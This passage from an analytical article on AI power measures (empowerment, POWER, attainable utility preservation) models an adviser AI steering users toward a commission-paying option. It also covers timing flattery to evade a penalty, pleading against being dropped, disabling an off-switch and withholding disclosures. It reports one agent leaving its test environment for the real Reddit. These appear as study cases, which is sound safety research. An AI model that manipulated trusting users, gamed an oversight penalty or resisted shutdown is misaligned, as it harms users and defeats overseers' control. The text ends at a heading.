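The contrarian's score of 2 bits makes sense if the adviser knows the pattern, but the calculation doesn't require the adviser to know it. An honest adviser that recommended the best offer to a contrarian every year would fail every time and still have maximum empowerment. Empowerment measures how predictably a user responds to advice, and an adviser can have that kind of influence over someone who distrusts it completely.

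### Bits and stakes

According to Amodei and colleagues, one flaw in penalising empowerment is that empowerment measures the precision of an agent's control more than its total impact. In their example, an agent can press a button that cuts off the electricity to a million homes. Its only choice is whether to press the button, so its empowerment is at most one bit.

An adviser that gives a head of state a yes-or-no recommendation on whether to go to war controls at most one bit, even if the head of state always follows it. That is half as much as an adviser with complete control over somebody's choice from a menu of four lunches. Including the consequences of the war in the measured state does not raise the limit, because someone who observes the outcome can learn at most which of the two recommendations the adviser made, however many people the war affects.

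The number of users raises a similar problem. Suppose an adviser has a million users, each with a follow rate of only 0.1. If it can send each user a different recommendation, and the state records every choice, the small capacities add up to about 20,000 bits. If it must send everyone the same recommendation, the total cannot exceed 2 bits. The recommended option attracts about 32.5% of users and each of the others about 22.5%, so the recommendation can be inferred almost perfectly from the totals, and the capacity is very close to 2 bits. On this measure, a broadcast that changes 75,000 people's jobs gives the adviser no more power than full control over one person's job.

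Empowerment also doesn't measure which outcomes the agent controls. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna et al., 2020) gives the example of an agent that breaks a vase but makes some other state reachable instead. Its empowerment can stay the same, so a penalty on lost empowerment would not discourage breaking the vase. In the four-option example, replacing four good job offers with four fraudulent ones would leave a fully trusted adviser's empowerment at 2 bits.

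Penalizing an agent for having empowerment can lead it to cause harm. Amodei and colleagues warn that such a penalty might lead an agent to destroy a vase to remove its own option of breaking it later. Similarly, an adviser might talk the user into an irreversible decision, or get three of the four offers withdrawn, because either would reduce its later empowerment over the choice to zero.

In the paper that introduced AUP, Turner and colleagues add that empowerment is "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding". They do not elaborate, but the adviser can illustrate the point. Suppose it has to name an option in two steps, first picking a pair (A and B, or C and D) and then an option within that pair. Its one-step empowerment is now at most 1 bit instead of 2, although it can still recommend the same four options to the same user. For a chatbot, one action could be a word, a message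 or a whole conversation, and its empowerment at a fixed horizon depends on which the modeller picks.

### What the adviser's actual advice carries

*Effective empowerment* drops the maximum and uses the agent's real behaviour. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, introduced the term for the influence of a person's actions on the future when an AI assistant is helping. They chose it partly because records of behaviour contain only actions that somebody took. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner apply the idea to AI agents. They take the state at a random later time, with nearer times more likely, and calculate the mutual information between the agent's current action and that later state, given the current state. Effective empowerment is the average of this mutual information over the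 states that the agent visits.

Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that this score cannot exceed the channel capacity. It also cannot exceed the entropy of the agent's choice of action in that state. If the situation completely determines what the adviser recommends, this entropy is zero. The recommendation then adds no information about the outcome beyond what the situation already provides, so the adviser scores zero no matter how much the user trusts it. Belikov gives the example of an agent that always turns left in one room and right in another. Its actions depend strongly on where it is, but its score in each room is close to zero.

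The table shows what this means for several advisers of the same fully trusting user, whose best offer is A.

| What the adviser recommends | Empowerment (bits) | Effective empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Always A, because it is the best offer | 2 | 0 |
| Always D, because D pays it a commission | 2 | 0 |
| A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time | 2 | 0.47 |
| One of the four at random | 2 | 2 |

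The adviser that picks at random gets the highest score, and the corrupt adviser scores no lower than the honest one. Effective empowerment is higher when more variation in an adviser's behavior carries through to the outcome, and a manipulator with a fixed aim produces no such variation. Abel and colleagues prove more generally that, over the same stretch of interaction, an agent's empowerment under its actual policy and its plasticity cannot add up to more than a fixed maximum. An adviser that responds fully to its user's circumstances therefore has less room to score highly for influencing those circumstances.

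These zeros depend on the record containing everything that determines the advice. Suppose the best offer varies between users, and the adviser knows each user's best offer but the record does not show it. An observer will see that recommendations vary and that users always take the recommended offer. If each offer is best equally often, the mutual information will be 2 bits, even if every user would have chosen the best offer without advice. Salge and colleagues guard against this error by defining empowerment in terms of interventions. An experimenter sets the action and watches what follows, so a hidden common cause cannot be mistaken for influence, as it can be in records of an agent's ordinary behaviour.

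### Estimating empowerment from text

Song and colleagues' estimation method, EELMA, addresses a problem with applying earlier methods to text. Those methods counted how often each action led to each state, but a program that counts strings treats "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different states even though they describe the same one.

EELMA takes an observation, the action that followed and a later observation from records of an agent at work. A pretrained language model and a small neural network convert each text into a list of numbers, ideally producing similar lists for different descriptions of the same state. Further networks are trained to pick out the true later observation from a batch that also contains later observations from other records, once with the action as an input and once without it. If the action makes the true later observation easier to identify,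 it carried information about that observation. The estimate of effective empowerment is the average difference between the scores with and without the action.

Song and colleagues checked EELMA on two text-based games in which they could also calculate the answer directly: a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. For individual states, the rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the direct calculation was between 0.80 and 0.94. When a language model reworded the descriptions of the grid, the typical error was 0.048 bits for EELMA and 0.302 for direct counting. EELMA was less accurate on reworded descriptions of the Tower of Hanoi, for which an appendix reports an average estimate of 0.025 bits when the true figure was 0.295.

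The games also show how strongly the score depends on the agent's skill. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason step by step, effective empowerment on the grid fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits. The channel capacity was unchanged because the grid and the permitted moves were the same.

A later test of EELMA used WebArena, a set of realistic websites where agents do tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. In three of the four domains, agents with higher estimated empowerment also earned more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The fourth domain, online shopping, showed no such relationship, possibly because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on reaching the right page. Across all four domains, the correlation was 0.39. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, had high estimated empowerment on tasks involving a copy of Reddit partly because it left the test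 environment in about 40% of its attempts, often for the real Reddit, and so visited many different irrelevant pages.

The second realistic test used τ-bench, in which agents handle customer-service requests with software tools. On airline tasks, larger versions of Qwen2.5 had higher empowerment (0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits) and earned more reward. On retail tasks the order was reversed. All three models failed at least 93% of the time, and the smaller ones made many different invalid requests, each with its own error message. EELMA counted the link between request and error message as influence. An adviser whose advice is ignored would get an inflated score in much the same way.

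In an experiment closer to the question of power, Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from a WebArena shop's administration site, so the agent had to find and enter a username and password. GPT-4o with a short memory succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. EELMA's average score was 0.268 bits for typing valid credentials and −0.094 for typing invalid ones. (True mutual information is never negative, so the second figure reflects estimation error.) EELMA gives an action a high score when the futures that follow it differ from those that usually follow from the same state. In principle, a message that wins a user's trust could score highly for the same reason as a correct password, provided that the agent does not send it every time.

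### Whether there was anyone to influence

None of these tests included a real person whose choices the agent could influence. The grid and the Tower of Hanoi involve no one besides the agent, and the WebArena agents clicked and typed on websites. Only *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes a conversation partner, a customer played by a language model.

Yao and colleagues also tried to leave the simulated customer in τ-bench with no decisions the agent could influence. Each customer has hidden instructions that set out their identity, intentions and preferences, and the team revised these until only one final state of the company's database counted as correct. The customer therefore resembles a checker with k = 1, although the agent still has some room to mislead. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but if only one of these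 is possible, prefers whichever saves more money. The customer relies on the agent for the amounts, so false figures could presumably change the decision. The scoring treats any such change as a failed task, and EELMA's results do not separate influence over the customer from the agent's direct changes to the database.

Simulated customers may also respond differently from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) repeated τ-bench with 451 human participants and compared them with 31 language models playing the same customers. The models were excessively cooperative, and they tended to change course quietly after an agent's mistake, whereas people pushed back. Agents also succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real ones. A response model estimated from such simulations could easily make users look more compliant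 than they are. The human results do not establish how people respond to advice on their own decisions either, because the participants were playing customers with assigned goals.

Empowerment, as defined, can include influence over other people's decisions. If the state includes the user's choice, a fully trusted adviser with four options has 2 bits of empowerment, all of it through that choice. Song and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment "does not capture" indirect influence over other agents' beliefs, decisions and actions, which is a fair description of their experiments but not a limit of the definition.

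## POWER and option counts: what a trusted adviser could achieve on average

Empowerment takes no account of what an agent might want. POWER brings goals into the calculation. Turner and colleagues define the POWER of a state s at discount factor γ as

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R is a reward function drawn at random from a distribution that the modeller chooses, and E is the average over those draws. V* is the optimal value for a given R, so the policy is optimised for each goal separately before averaging. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent is already in that state and can't control its reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a discounted total into an average per step. For example, a reward of 1 at every step after the current one adds up to 9 at γ = 0.9, and the factor scales it back to 1. Without this factor, the total would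 usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

### The adviser's average

Suppose that the user in the four-option example chooses once and for all, so that each outcome state lasts forever. Suppose also that the reward for each outcome is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. For any given set of rewards, the adviser does best by recommending the option with the highest one. The highest of n such numbers averages n/(n + 1), which is 0.8 for four options, while a random pick averages 0.5. The adviser's score is therefore

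POWER = 0.8q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 0.3q

The discount factor cancels out because there is only one choice and its result is permanent.

POWER therefore counts trust as power, in direct proportion to the follow rate. Raising the follow rate from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.03 to POWER, and so does raising it from 0.9 to 1. The same changes add 0.02 and 0.50 bits of empowerment, respectively. Trust accounts for only the 0.3q term in POWER. The other 0.5 remains even if everyone ignores the adviser, because the user's random pick serves the adviser's goal moderately well by luck. An ignored adviser has 0 bits of empowerment.

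With a checker who finds k options acceptable, the adviser can get the best of those k, so its POWER is k/(k + 1). With a contrarian, its POWER is 0.8, because an adviser that knows the contrarian's pattern can get the option it wants by recommending that option's partner.

That last score assumes that the adviser follows the optimal policy for each goal, even if it doesn't know what that policy is. Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a lottery: some policy has you buying the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win. Their variant, *suboptimal POWER*, replaces the optimal policy for each goal with the best one the agent knows about. The last column of the table applies it to a naive adviser that always recommends the option it wants.

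| User | Empowerment (bits) | POWER | Suboptimal POWER, naive adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind follower, q = 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Blind follower, q = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Blind follower, q = 0.9 | 1.50 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Blind follower, q = 1 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Checker, k = 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Checker, k = 1, or committed user | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Contrarian with fixed pairs | 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
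| Avoids the recommended option, picks another at random | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

A naive adviser does worse with a contrarian than with someone who ignores it, which fits the ordinary idea of distrust better than a score of 2 bits does. But this variant requires the modeller to know what the adviser understands about the user, as well as how the user would respond.

POWER and empowerment can also rank users in opposite orders. A blind follower with q = 0.4 gives the adviser 0.29 bits of empowerment and a POWER of 0.62. The user in the last row of the table gives it more empowerment (0.42 bits) but less POWER (0.60), because an adviser that can only rule out one option usually can't get the one it wants.

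Empowerment also depends on what the user does when not following advice, but POWER in this example does not. If the user always fell back on option A instead of picking at random, an adviser with q = 0.5 would have 0.81 bits of empowerment instead of 0.45. Its POWER would still be 0.65, since any fallback is worth 0.5 on average when the rewards are interchangeable.

### Counting options

A simpler approach is to count the futures an agent can bring about. Turner and colleagues describe each available future by how often the agent would visit each state, with later visits discounted. They call a future *non-dominated* if it is strictly the best available for at least one reward function and discount factor. The *option count* is the number of non-dominated futures.

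Whenever q is above 0, the four recommendations lead to four different sets of probabilities, each of which is the best for some goal. At q = 0 they all lead to the same set. The option count is therefore 4 whether the user follows one recommendation in a thousand or every one, so it shows that the adviser has influence but not how much. For checkers, whose responses are certain, the count is k and does track the adviser's influence.

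Option counts matter because Turner and colleagues' theorems compare sets of options. One theorem proves that if state A's options include a copy of state B's non-dominated options, up to a relabelling of states, then A has at least as much POWER as B for "most" reward distributions. "Most" here means that, among all the ways of reassigning any given distribution's rewards among the states, at least as many give A strictly more POWER than B as give it strictly less.

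By a related theorem, keeping options open tends to be optimal. Suppose the adviser can either commit the user to A, or turn them against A but leave them willing to choose B, C or D on its advice. If the four outcomes have different rewards and only the long run matters, A is best in a quarter of the reassignments, so keeping the user open to advice is optimal in the other three quarters.

The theorems apply less directly to partial trust. The user chooses the recommended option with probability 0.625 at q = 0.5 and 0.925 at q = 0.9. Relabelling states cannot turn one probability into the other, so neither trust level's options include a copy of the other's. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness in an environment can make their conditions hard to meet.

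For the blind follower, however, a higher q never reduces attainable value for any goal that depends only on which option the user takes. The best of four rewards is never lower than their average, so moving probability from a random pick to the recommended option can't lower the adviser's expected reward. POWER therefore can't fall under any distribution of such goals.

An agent can also have more POWER available without having a reason to seek it. Turner and colleagues construct an environment where one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the second is optimal for two thirds of goals. Building trust can have the same structure. Suppose a user would accept A or B today, and would also accept C after a year of good advice. An adviser whose favourite is A or B gains nothing from the extra trust, and should make its recommendation now if delay has any downside. Only an adviser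 that wants C should spend the year building trust.

The original theorems apply to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extends them to other decision-makers, including some that learn from experience. Turner adds in his thesis that when more power is at stake, a larger proportion of an agent's possible settings lead it to seek power. It remains a conjecture that trained agents will gather resources at other agents' expense. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER tends to disempower others.

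### Trust that the user can withdraw

So far the user has made one choice, and no recommendation could make the adviser lose its influence. Now suppose the choice recurs every period, γ is 0.9, and the user starts with a follow rate of 0.9. If the adviser ever recommends something the user dislikes, the user ignores the adviser from then on and picks at random. The adviser's reward depends only on which option the user takes.

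Consider an adviser whose favourite option is one the user dislikes. If trust never lapsed, it could recommend this option every time and average 0.77. If it uses its trust at once, it gets that average for only one period. With γ = 0.9, the next choice carries a tenth of the total weight and all later ones carry nine tenths, so the average is

0.1 × 0.77 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.527

Almost all of the benefit of trust disappears. If the user takes n periods to stop listening, the average is 0.5 + 0.27(1 − γⁿ), where γ is the adviser's discount factor, so the result depends heavily on how fast the user reacts and how much the adviser discounts the future.

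| Periods before the user stops listening | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.635 | 0.527 | 0.503 |
| 5 | 0.762 | 0.611 | 0.513 |
| 10 | 0.770 | 0.676 | 0.526 |
| Never | 0.770 | 0.770 | 0.770 |

These are the averages for one strategy, using trust up immediately. POWER assumes the best strategy for each goal, and the adviser has an alternative, which is to recommend only options the user likes and keep the trust. Let M be the reward for its favourite option, m the average reward of all four, and L the reward for the best option that the user likes. Using up the trust is better only if

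L < (1 − γ)M + γm

The follow rate doesn't appear in this condition because it multiplies the gains from both strategies equally. If M is 0.9 and m is 0.5, the adviser should use up its trust when L is below 0.54 at γ = 0.9, or below 0.70 at γ = 0.5. A patient adviser gives up its influence only if the options it can safely recommend are little better than a random pick. An adviser that expects a newer model to replace it soon effectively has a lower γ, so it has more to gain from using up its trust.

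The threat of losing trust therefore limits the adviser in roughly the way a checker does. If the user likes two of the four options, an adviser that always recommends the better of those two averages 0.9 × 0.67 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.65. Its POWER is at least that high, compared with 0.67 with a checker who accepts only two options and 0.77 with a user whose trust never lapses. But this limit depends on the adviser's own calculation, so nothing stops the first bad recommendation from succeeding if the adviser values immediate reward enough or misjudges what the user dislikes.

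Real users may be more forgiving. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, students still had an implied follow rate of 0.35 after the adviser had been wrong four times. If one disliked recommendation reduced q from 0.9 only to 0.35, using trust at once would yield 0.62 instead of 0.527. A modeller who sets q from a single snapshot of behaviour cannot tell which number applies, because the snapshot does not show how trust changes after bad advice.

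### A user who does not react to the adviser's goal

The POWER calculation varies the adviser's goal but keeps the model of the user's responses fixed. The user follows 90% of recommendations (q = 0.9) whether the adviser's goal is to find them the best job or to earn a commission. This is realistic if the goal is hidden and the advice looks the same, but less realistic if the user learns about the goal. If a warning about the adviser's bias cut q by 28%, as it cut persuasion in the study by DiGiuseppe and Robison, q would fall to about 0.65 and POWER would fall from 0.77 to 0.69. The standard calculation therefore best describes an adviser that secretly acquires a new goal and keeps the trust it earned under the old one.

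*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* presents a version for several decision-makers, which Stavrianos worked on with Turner. Each player has a *type*, which determines their rewards, and a strategy, which gives their action for each type. A player's POWER is the highest reward they could expect, averaged over their possible types, if everyone else kept to their current strategies. In the comments, Turner says he first considered a definition in which the other players try to defeat whatever goal the player has. In the four-option example, a user who knew the adviser's goal and always chose the option the adviser liked least would reduce the adviser's score to 0.2, while a user who always did what the adviser wanted would raise it to 0.8.

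Stavrianos proves that in constant-sum games, where one player's gain is always another's loss, the players' POWER adds up to at least the fixed total of rewards. It equals that total only at a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. For example, two beginners at chess can both have the power to win, because an expert playing in place of either one could beat the other.

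Misplaced trust has the same effect. Suppose the adviser recommends its favourite option and the user, who knows nothing else about the options, always takes it. The table compares a user whose interests match the adviser's with one whose reward is 1 minus the adviser's.

| Interests | Adviser's POWER | User's POWER | What the user gets by following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
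| Opposed | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

With opposed interests, the user could do better by taking any option except the recommended one, and would then get 0.6. The two POWER scores add up to 1.4, although the players' rewards always total 1. At an equilibrium in which the adviser's recommendations carry no information and the user ignores them, each would have a POWER of 0.5. Much of the adviser's POWER over the user in the second row comes from the user's mistake, and would disappear if the user understood the situation. But the adviser's score is the same in both rows, so we can't tell from it whether the trust is a mistake.

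One reader of the article objected that the definition holds the other players' strategies fixed, when most of the difficulty is in finding out what they would do. For an adviser, that means estimating the response model.

Edouard Harris tested another multi-agent version of POWER in simulation, with one agent representing a human and the other an AI on a grid of nine squares. The human agent first learned the best policy for each of its possible goals while the AI moved at random. Harris then froze those policies and let the AI learn the best response to them, on the assumption that AI systems learn much faster than people. The human's POWER is what its old policies achieve after the AI has adapted, so this version, unlike the original measure, does not assume that the human plays optimally.

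When the two agents had identical goals, the human's POWER was higher in positions where the AI had more options. It was even slightly higher with the AI in the centre and the human in a corner (0.921) than with the positions reversed (0.914). When their goals were independent, the human had less POWER where the AI had more options, and the correlation between the two agents' POWER across positions was about −0.5, even though neither could physically block the other. With Harris's method of mixing the two cases, this correlation stayed negative until the correlation between the agents' goals reached about 0.2. Harris concludes that agents whose final goals do not compete still tend to compete over positions that are useful for reaching them.

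The identical-goals case resembles well-placed trust, in which a person gains when a capable helper has more freedom to act. However, the simulated human never learns that the AI exists or what its goals are. A user can ask an adviser about its interests, seek a second opinion or change their habits, but a model with fixed policies leaves out these responses.

### Which goals to average over

The score of 0.8 for a fully trusted adviser depends on treating every assignment of rewards as equally likely. Thorstad (2024) calls this kind of assumption "designer neutrality" in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. He argues that people who build AI systems choose what to reward, so a theory that ignores their choices shows at most that they should use some judgement. Thorstad (2026) adds an analogy in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Someone deciding whether to help an old lady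 across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values of these outcomes favour a crime, but that does not make a decent person likely to commit one.

Turner and colleagues partly anticipate the objection. They note that some reassignments of rewards may be more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they warn that bad ones may be hard to avoid. Turner has since gone further. His website's copy of Stavrianos's article carries a warning that it is a misconception to treat reward functions as goals, because rewards shape an AI during training and do not necessarily become its goals.

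These points count more against POWER as a forecast than as a measure of capability. A trusted adviser could get somebody to accept a terrible job whether or not it ever would. Thorstad himself observes that power in this sense is compatible with wanting to benefit humanity. But even a measure of capability needs weights for different goals, and the weights can reverse a comparison between users. Take a checker who would accept only A, the best offer, and a blind follower with q = 0.9. An adviser whose goal is to get the user to take A always succeeds with the checker and succeeds 92.5% of the time with the blind follower. An adviser that earns a commission on D never succeeds with the checker and succeeds 92.5% of the time with the blind follower. If the modeller gives the honest goal (A) a weight of 99% and the corrupt goal (D) 1%, the checker gives the adviser more POWER (0.99) than the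 blind follower does (0.925). With equal weights, the checker gives it less (0.5, against 0.925). Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, similarly finds that we cannot always rank an agent's options by power without information about its final goals.

The result also depends on how the outcomes are described. Thorstad imagines replacing an AI's single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that it can never leave. By the logic of the theorems, most goals would now favour going there because it contains so many options. He argues that if a sophisticated agent would see that these states are all much the same, counting states is a poor guide to what such an agent would do.

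The adviser's score has the same weakness. If option A came in 100 versions that differed only in the colour of the office carpet, and each had its own independent reward, a fully trusted adviser's POWER would rise from 0.80 to 0.99. The problem is worse if the state includes the chat transcript. If every combination of recommendation and choice has its own reward, an adviser that the user ignores scores about 0.65, the same as one with q = 0.5 in the original example. This is because some of the adviser's goals are now about what it says, and it can achieve those even if the user ignores it.

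Turner replies in *MDPs are not subjective* that modellers are not free to invent such states. Someone who says that a ghost in the video game Pac-Man corresponds to an astronomical number of states is making a testable, and false, claim about how the agent represents the game. This reply works best for an agent whose designers specified its states and actions. For an adviser built on a language model, the modeller has to decide whether the state contains the user's job, the user's opinion of the adviser or every word of the conversation. A measure of influence over the job should use rewards that depend only on the job.

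## Attainable utility preservation: gaining, holding, using and losing trust

Empowerment and POWER score the situation an adviser is in, whereas AUP scores each action it takes. Under AUP, an adviser with a given level of trust can therefore receive no penalty or a large one, depending on what it does.

On AXRP, Turner described AUP as a correction to a partial goal such as "Make me widgets", which leaves out whatever the designers forgot to mention. An adviser's ability to achieve other goals depends on what its users will do, so any message that changes how willing they are to follow its advice can incur AUP's penalty.

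### The penalty, its scale and its weight

In the AUP paper, Turner and colleagues add up the changes over a set of auxiliary reward functions:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here, ∅ is the action of doing nothing, which for an adviser means silence. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could achieve on auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and Qᵢ(s, ∅) is the most it could achieve after doing nothing. The vertical bars take the absolute value of each difference, so gains and losses both count.

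The size of this sum depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards. Doubling every reward leaves the goals the same but doubles the penalty. Turner and colleagues therefore divide it by a scale term, which can be the total that the agent could achieve after doing nothing:

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The agent then maximizes a corrected reward:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

R is the primary reward, the goal the designers gave the agent, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Turner and colleagues say λ loosely expresses how wrong the designers think R might be. At λ = 0, the agent pursues R with no penalty.

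### Four things to do with trust

For the four-option example, we use one auxiliary reward function per option, which gives a reward of 1 if the user takes that option and 0 otherwise, and we ignore discounting. If the user will follow the adviser with probability q in a later choice, the adviser can achieve an expected reward of 0.25 + 0.75q under each function by recommending the matching option at that point. This is 0.625 at q = 0.5 and 0.925 at q = 0.9.

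| What the adviser does | Each value after silence | Each value after the action | Penalty | Scale | Scaled penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains trust before a later choice (q from 0.5 to 0.9) | 0.625 | 0.925 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 0.48 |
| Loses trust before a later choice (q from 0.9 to 0.5) | 0.925 | 0.625 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 0.32 |
| Holds trust it already has (q = 0.9) | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0 | 3.7 | 0 |
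| Uses trust on a choice being made now (q = 0.9) | 0.25 | 0.925 for the recommended option, 0.025 for the others | 1.35 | 1 | 1.35 |
| Uses trust on a choice being made now (q = 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.625 for the recommended option, 0.125 for the others | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

Gaining trust raises all four values by 0.30, for a penalty of 1.2. Losing the same amount of trust also gives a penalty of 1.2, but the scaled penalty is smaller because the penalty is divided by a total that is larger when the adviser starts with more trust. For the same reason, gaining trust gradually gives a slightly smaller scaled penalty. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 in four equal steps gives a total scaled penalty of 0.41, compared with 0.48 in one step.

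AUP differs most from the other two measures in the third row. An adviser whose users already follow 90% of its recommendations has 1.50 bits of empowerment and a POWER of 0.77, but AUP does not penalize it for being in that position. A new adviser that inherits the users of an older, well-liked one might never incur a penalty for their trust.

In the last two rows, the user is choosing now and will pick at random if the adviser stays silent. The scaled penalty is 1.5q, so an identically worded recommendation incurs a larger penalty if the user trusts the adviser more. The penalty is the same whether the adviser recommends A, the best offer, or D, the offer that pays it a commission, because all four options appear in the auxiliary set on equal terms.

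The penalty for losing trust can also discourage disclosure. Suppose the adviser could disclose that it earns a commission on D, and that this would lower q from 0.9 to 0.5. AUP penalises the disclosure by 0.32 but doesn't penalise silence. Turner anticipated a form of this problem in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 post in which he first proposed AUP. If people threaten to shut an AI down when they see it misbehave, the AI will avoid actions that make shutdown more likely, which he called an *approval incentive*. He added that it would then do small bad things only if it was "practically sure we won't find out". The incentive usefully discourages misbehaviour that people can observe, but it also discourages the AI from disclosing what they can't.

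### What silence would have done

All these scores depend on what happens if the adviser says nothing. So far, when the adviser said nothing, the user either picked at random or waited for a later choice. The next table varies what happens without advice, for a choice the user faces now. It uses q = 0.9, meaning the user follows the recommendation with probability 0.9 and otherwise does what they would have done without it.

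| If the adviser says nothing, the user ... | Scaled penalty for recommending A | Scaled penalty for recommending D |
|---|---|---|
| picks at random | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| waits and asks again tomorrow | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| takes A | 0 | 1.80 |
| takes D | 1.80 | 0 |

In the second row, the recommendation adds nothing to what the adviser could achieve on the recommended option, since it could have recommended that option tomorrow. The penalty comes entirely from the three options it can no longer bring about. (In this row, if the user doesn't follow, they pick at random.)

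The last two rows show that AUP favors whatever would have happened anyway. If the user was about to take the best job, AUP heavily penalizes the corrupt adviser for steering them to D and doesn't penalize the honest one for confirming their choice. If the user was about to accept D and D is a fraud, the penalty is 1.80 for talking them out of it and zero for encouraging them.

Silence can also change trust, because a user who asks a direct question and gets no reply may think less of the adviser. Suppose silence would lower q from 0.9 to 0.5 before a later choice. An ordinary, competent answer that leaves q at 0.9 then has the same penalty as gaining trust, 0.48, because AUP compares the answer with silence. Holding trust therefore avoids a penalty only if the adviser would also keep that trust by doing nothing.

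Turner and colleagues considered three baselines. The *starting state* baseline compares the present with the initial state, which penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. The *inaction* baseline compares the present with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The AUP penalty uses *stepwise inaction*, which makes a new comparison at each step between acting and doing nothing.

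Turner and colleagues reject plain inaction as a baseline because of how it treats a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from disposal. Without the robot the vase would be gone, so the penalty continues for as long as the vase exists, and the robot can end it by collecting its reward and then throwing the vase away. The same problem arises with trust. Suppose an adviser raises q from 0.5 to 0.9 in the first of five years, and the user will make their choice after the fifth. The unscaled penalty is 1.2, applied once, under stepwise inaction, but 1.2 every year, or 6.0 in total, under plain inaction. Under plain inaction, the adviser could reduce that total by making the user trust it less again. The lack of a penalty for holding trust under stepwise inaction is therefore a side effect of a choice that Turner and colleagues made for other reasons.

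According to Turner and colleagues, each baseline rests on an assumption about what keeps the correct goal achievable. For the starting state baseline, the assumption is that the world began in a suitable condition. For stepwise inaction, it is that other processes, including people, keep adjusting the world in response to what the agent does. A user does adjust in response to an adviser, but the fraud example shows that the adjustment can go badly without advice.

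### Why gains count as well as losses

Attainable utility preservation penalizes an AI for gaining capability as well as losing it, even though designers would presumably be glad if the AI got better at the correct goal. An earlier method, relative reachability, penalizes only losses. Turner and colleagues count gains because of how an agent might respond to shutdown. Suppose an agent predicts that it will be switched off if it does nothing. A switched-off agent can achieve nothing, so hiding in the factory would raise its attainable values on every auxiliary goal. A penalty on losses alone would be zero, and the agent would have no reason to let its designers correct it.

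An adviser is in a similar position when a user is about to stop listening to it. If the adviser says nothing, q falls to 0 and each attainable value falls to 0.25. If it successfully pleads for another chance, q stays at 0.9 and each value is 0.925. The scaled penalty for the plea is 2.7, higher than any in the tables above. If only losses counted, there would be no penalty for the plea or for gaining a neutral user's trust. The penalty for using trust on a present choice at q = 0.9 would be 0.675 instead of 1.35, because the sum would exclude the gain on the recommended option.

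The penalty lets an adviser accept a dissatisfied user's decision to leave without trying to prevent it, which is close to what safety researchers want. But it also lets the adviser stay silent when the user is leaving because of a misunderstanding that one sentence could clear up.

### Trust that pays off later

The formula compares taking one action with doing nothing for one step, and assumes the agent then acts optimally for each auxiliary goal. This can hide an effect that takes several steps to appear. In Turner and colleagues' example, an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal is to stay on. Disabling the switch at the first step earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, worth 1/(1 − γ). Waiting at the first step is worth γ/(1 − γ), because an agent optimizing for staying on would disable the switch at the second. The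 difference is exactly 1. At γ = 0.996, the value used in their experiments, comparing disabling the switch with being shut down would have given a difference of 250.

Suppose that, in the four-option example, a flattering message would raise q from 0.5 to 0.9. The adviser can send it on Monday or Tuesday, and the user will choose on Wednesday with the adviser's help. Each attainable value is 0.925 whether or not the adviser sends the message on Monday, because it could still send it on Tuesday. The penalty for sending it on Monday is therefore zero. If the adviser waited until Tuesday, the penalty would be 0.48, so it can avoid the penalty by flattering the user a day earlier.

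Turner and colleagues propose to fix this with a *rollout*. They use a model of the environment to simulate the action followed by a period of inaction, and compare the result with inaction throughout. In the example, this means comparing flattery on Monday and silence on Tuesday with silence on both days, which restores the penalty of 0.48. But if the rollout continues past Wednesday, the simulated adviser says nothing when the user chooses, so the user picks at random in both cases and the extra trust makes no difference. The 2018 version of AUP took the larger of an immediate penalty and a long-term one, partly to catch effects that fade before the end of the rollout, but in this case both would be zero. To measure trust, the modeller therefore needs to know when the user will make decisions.

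### How heavy the penalty has to be

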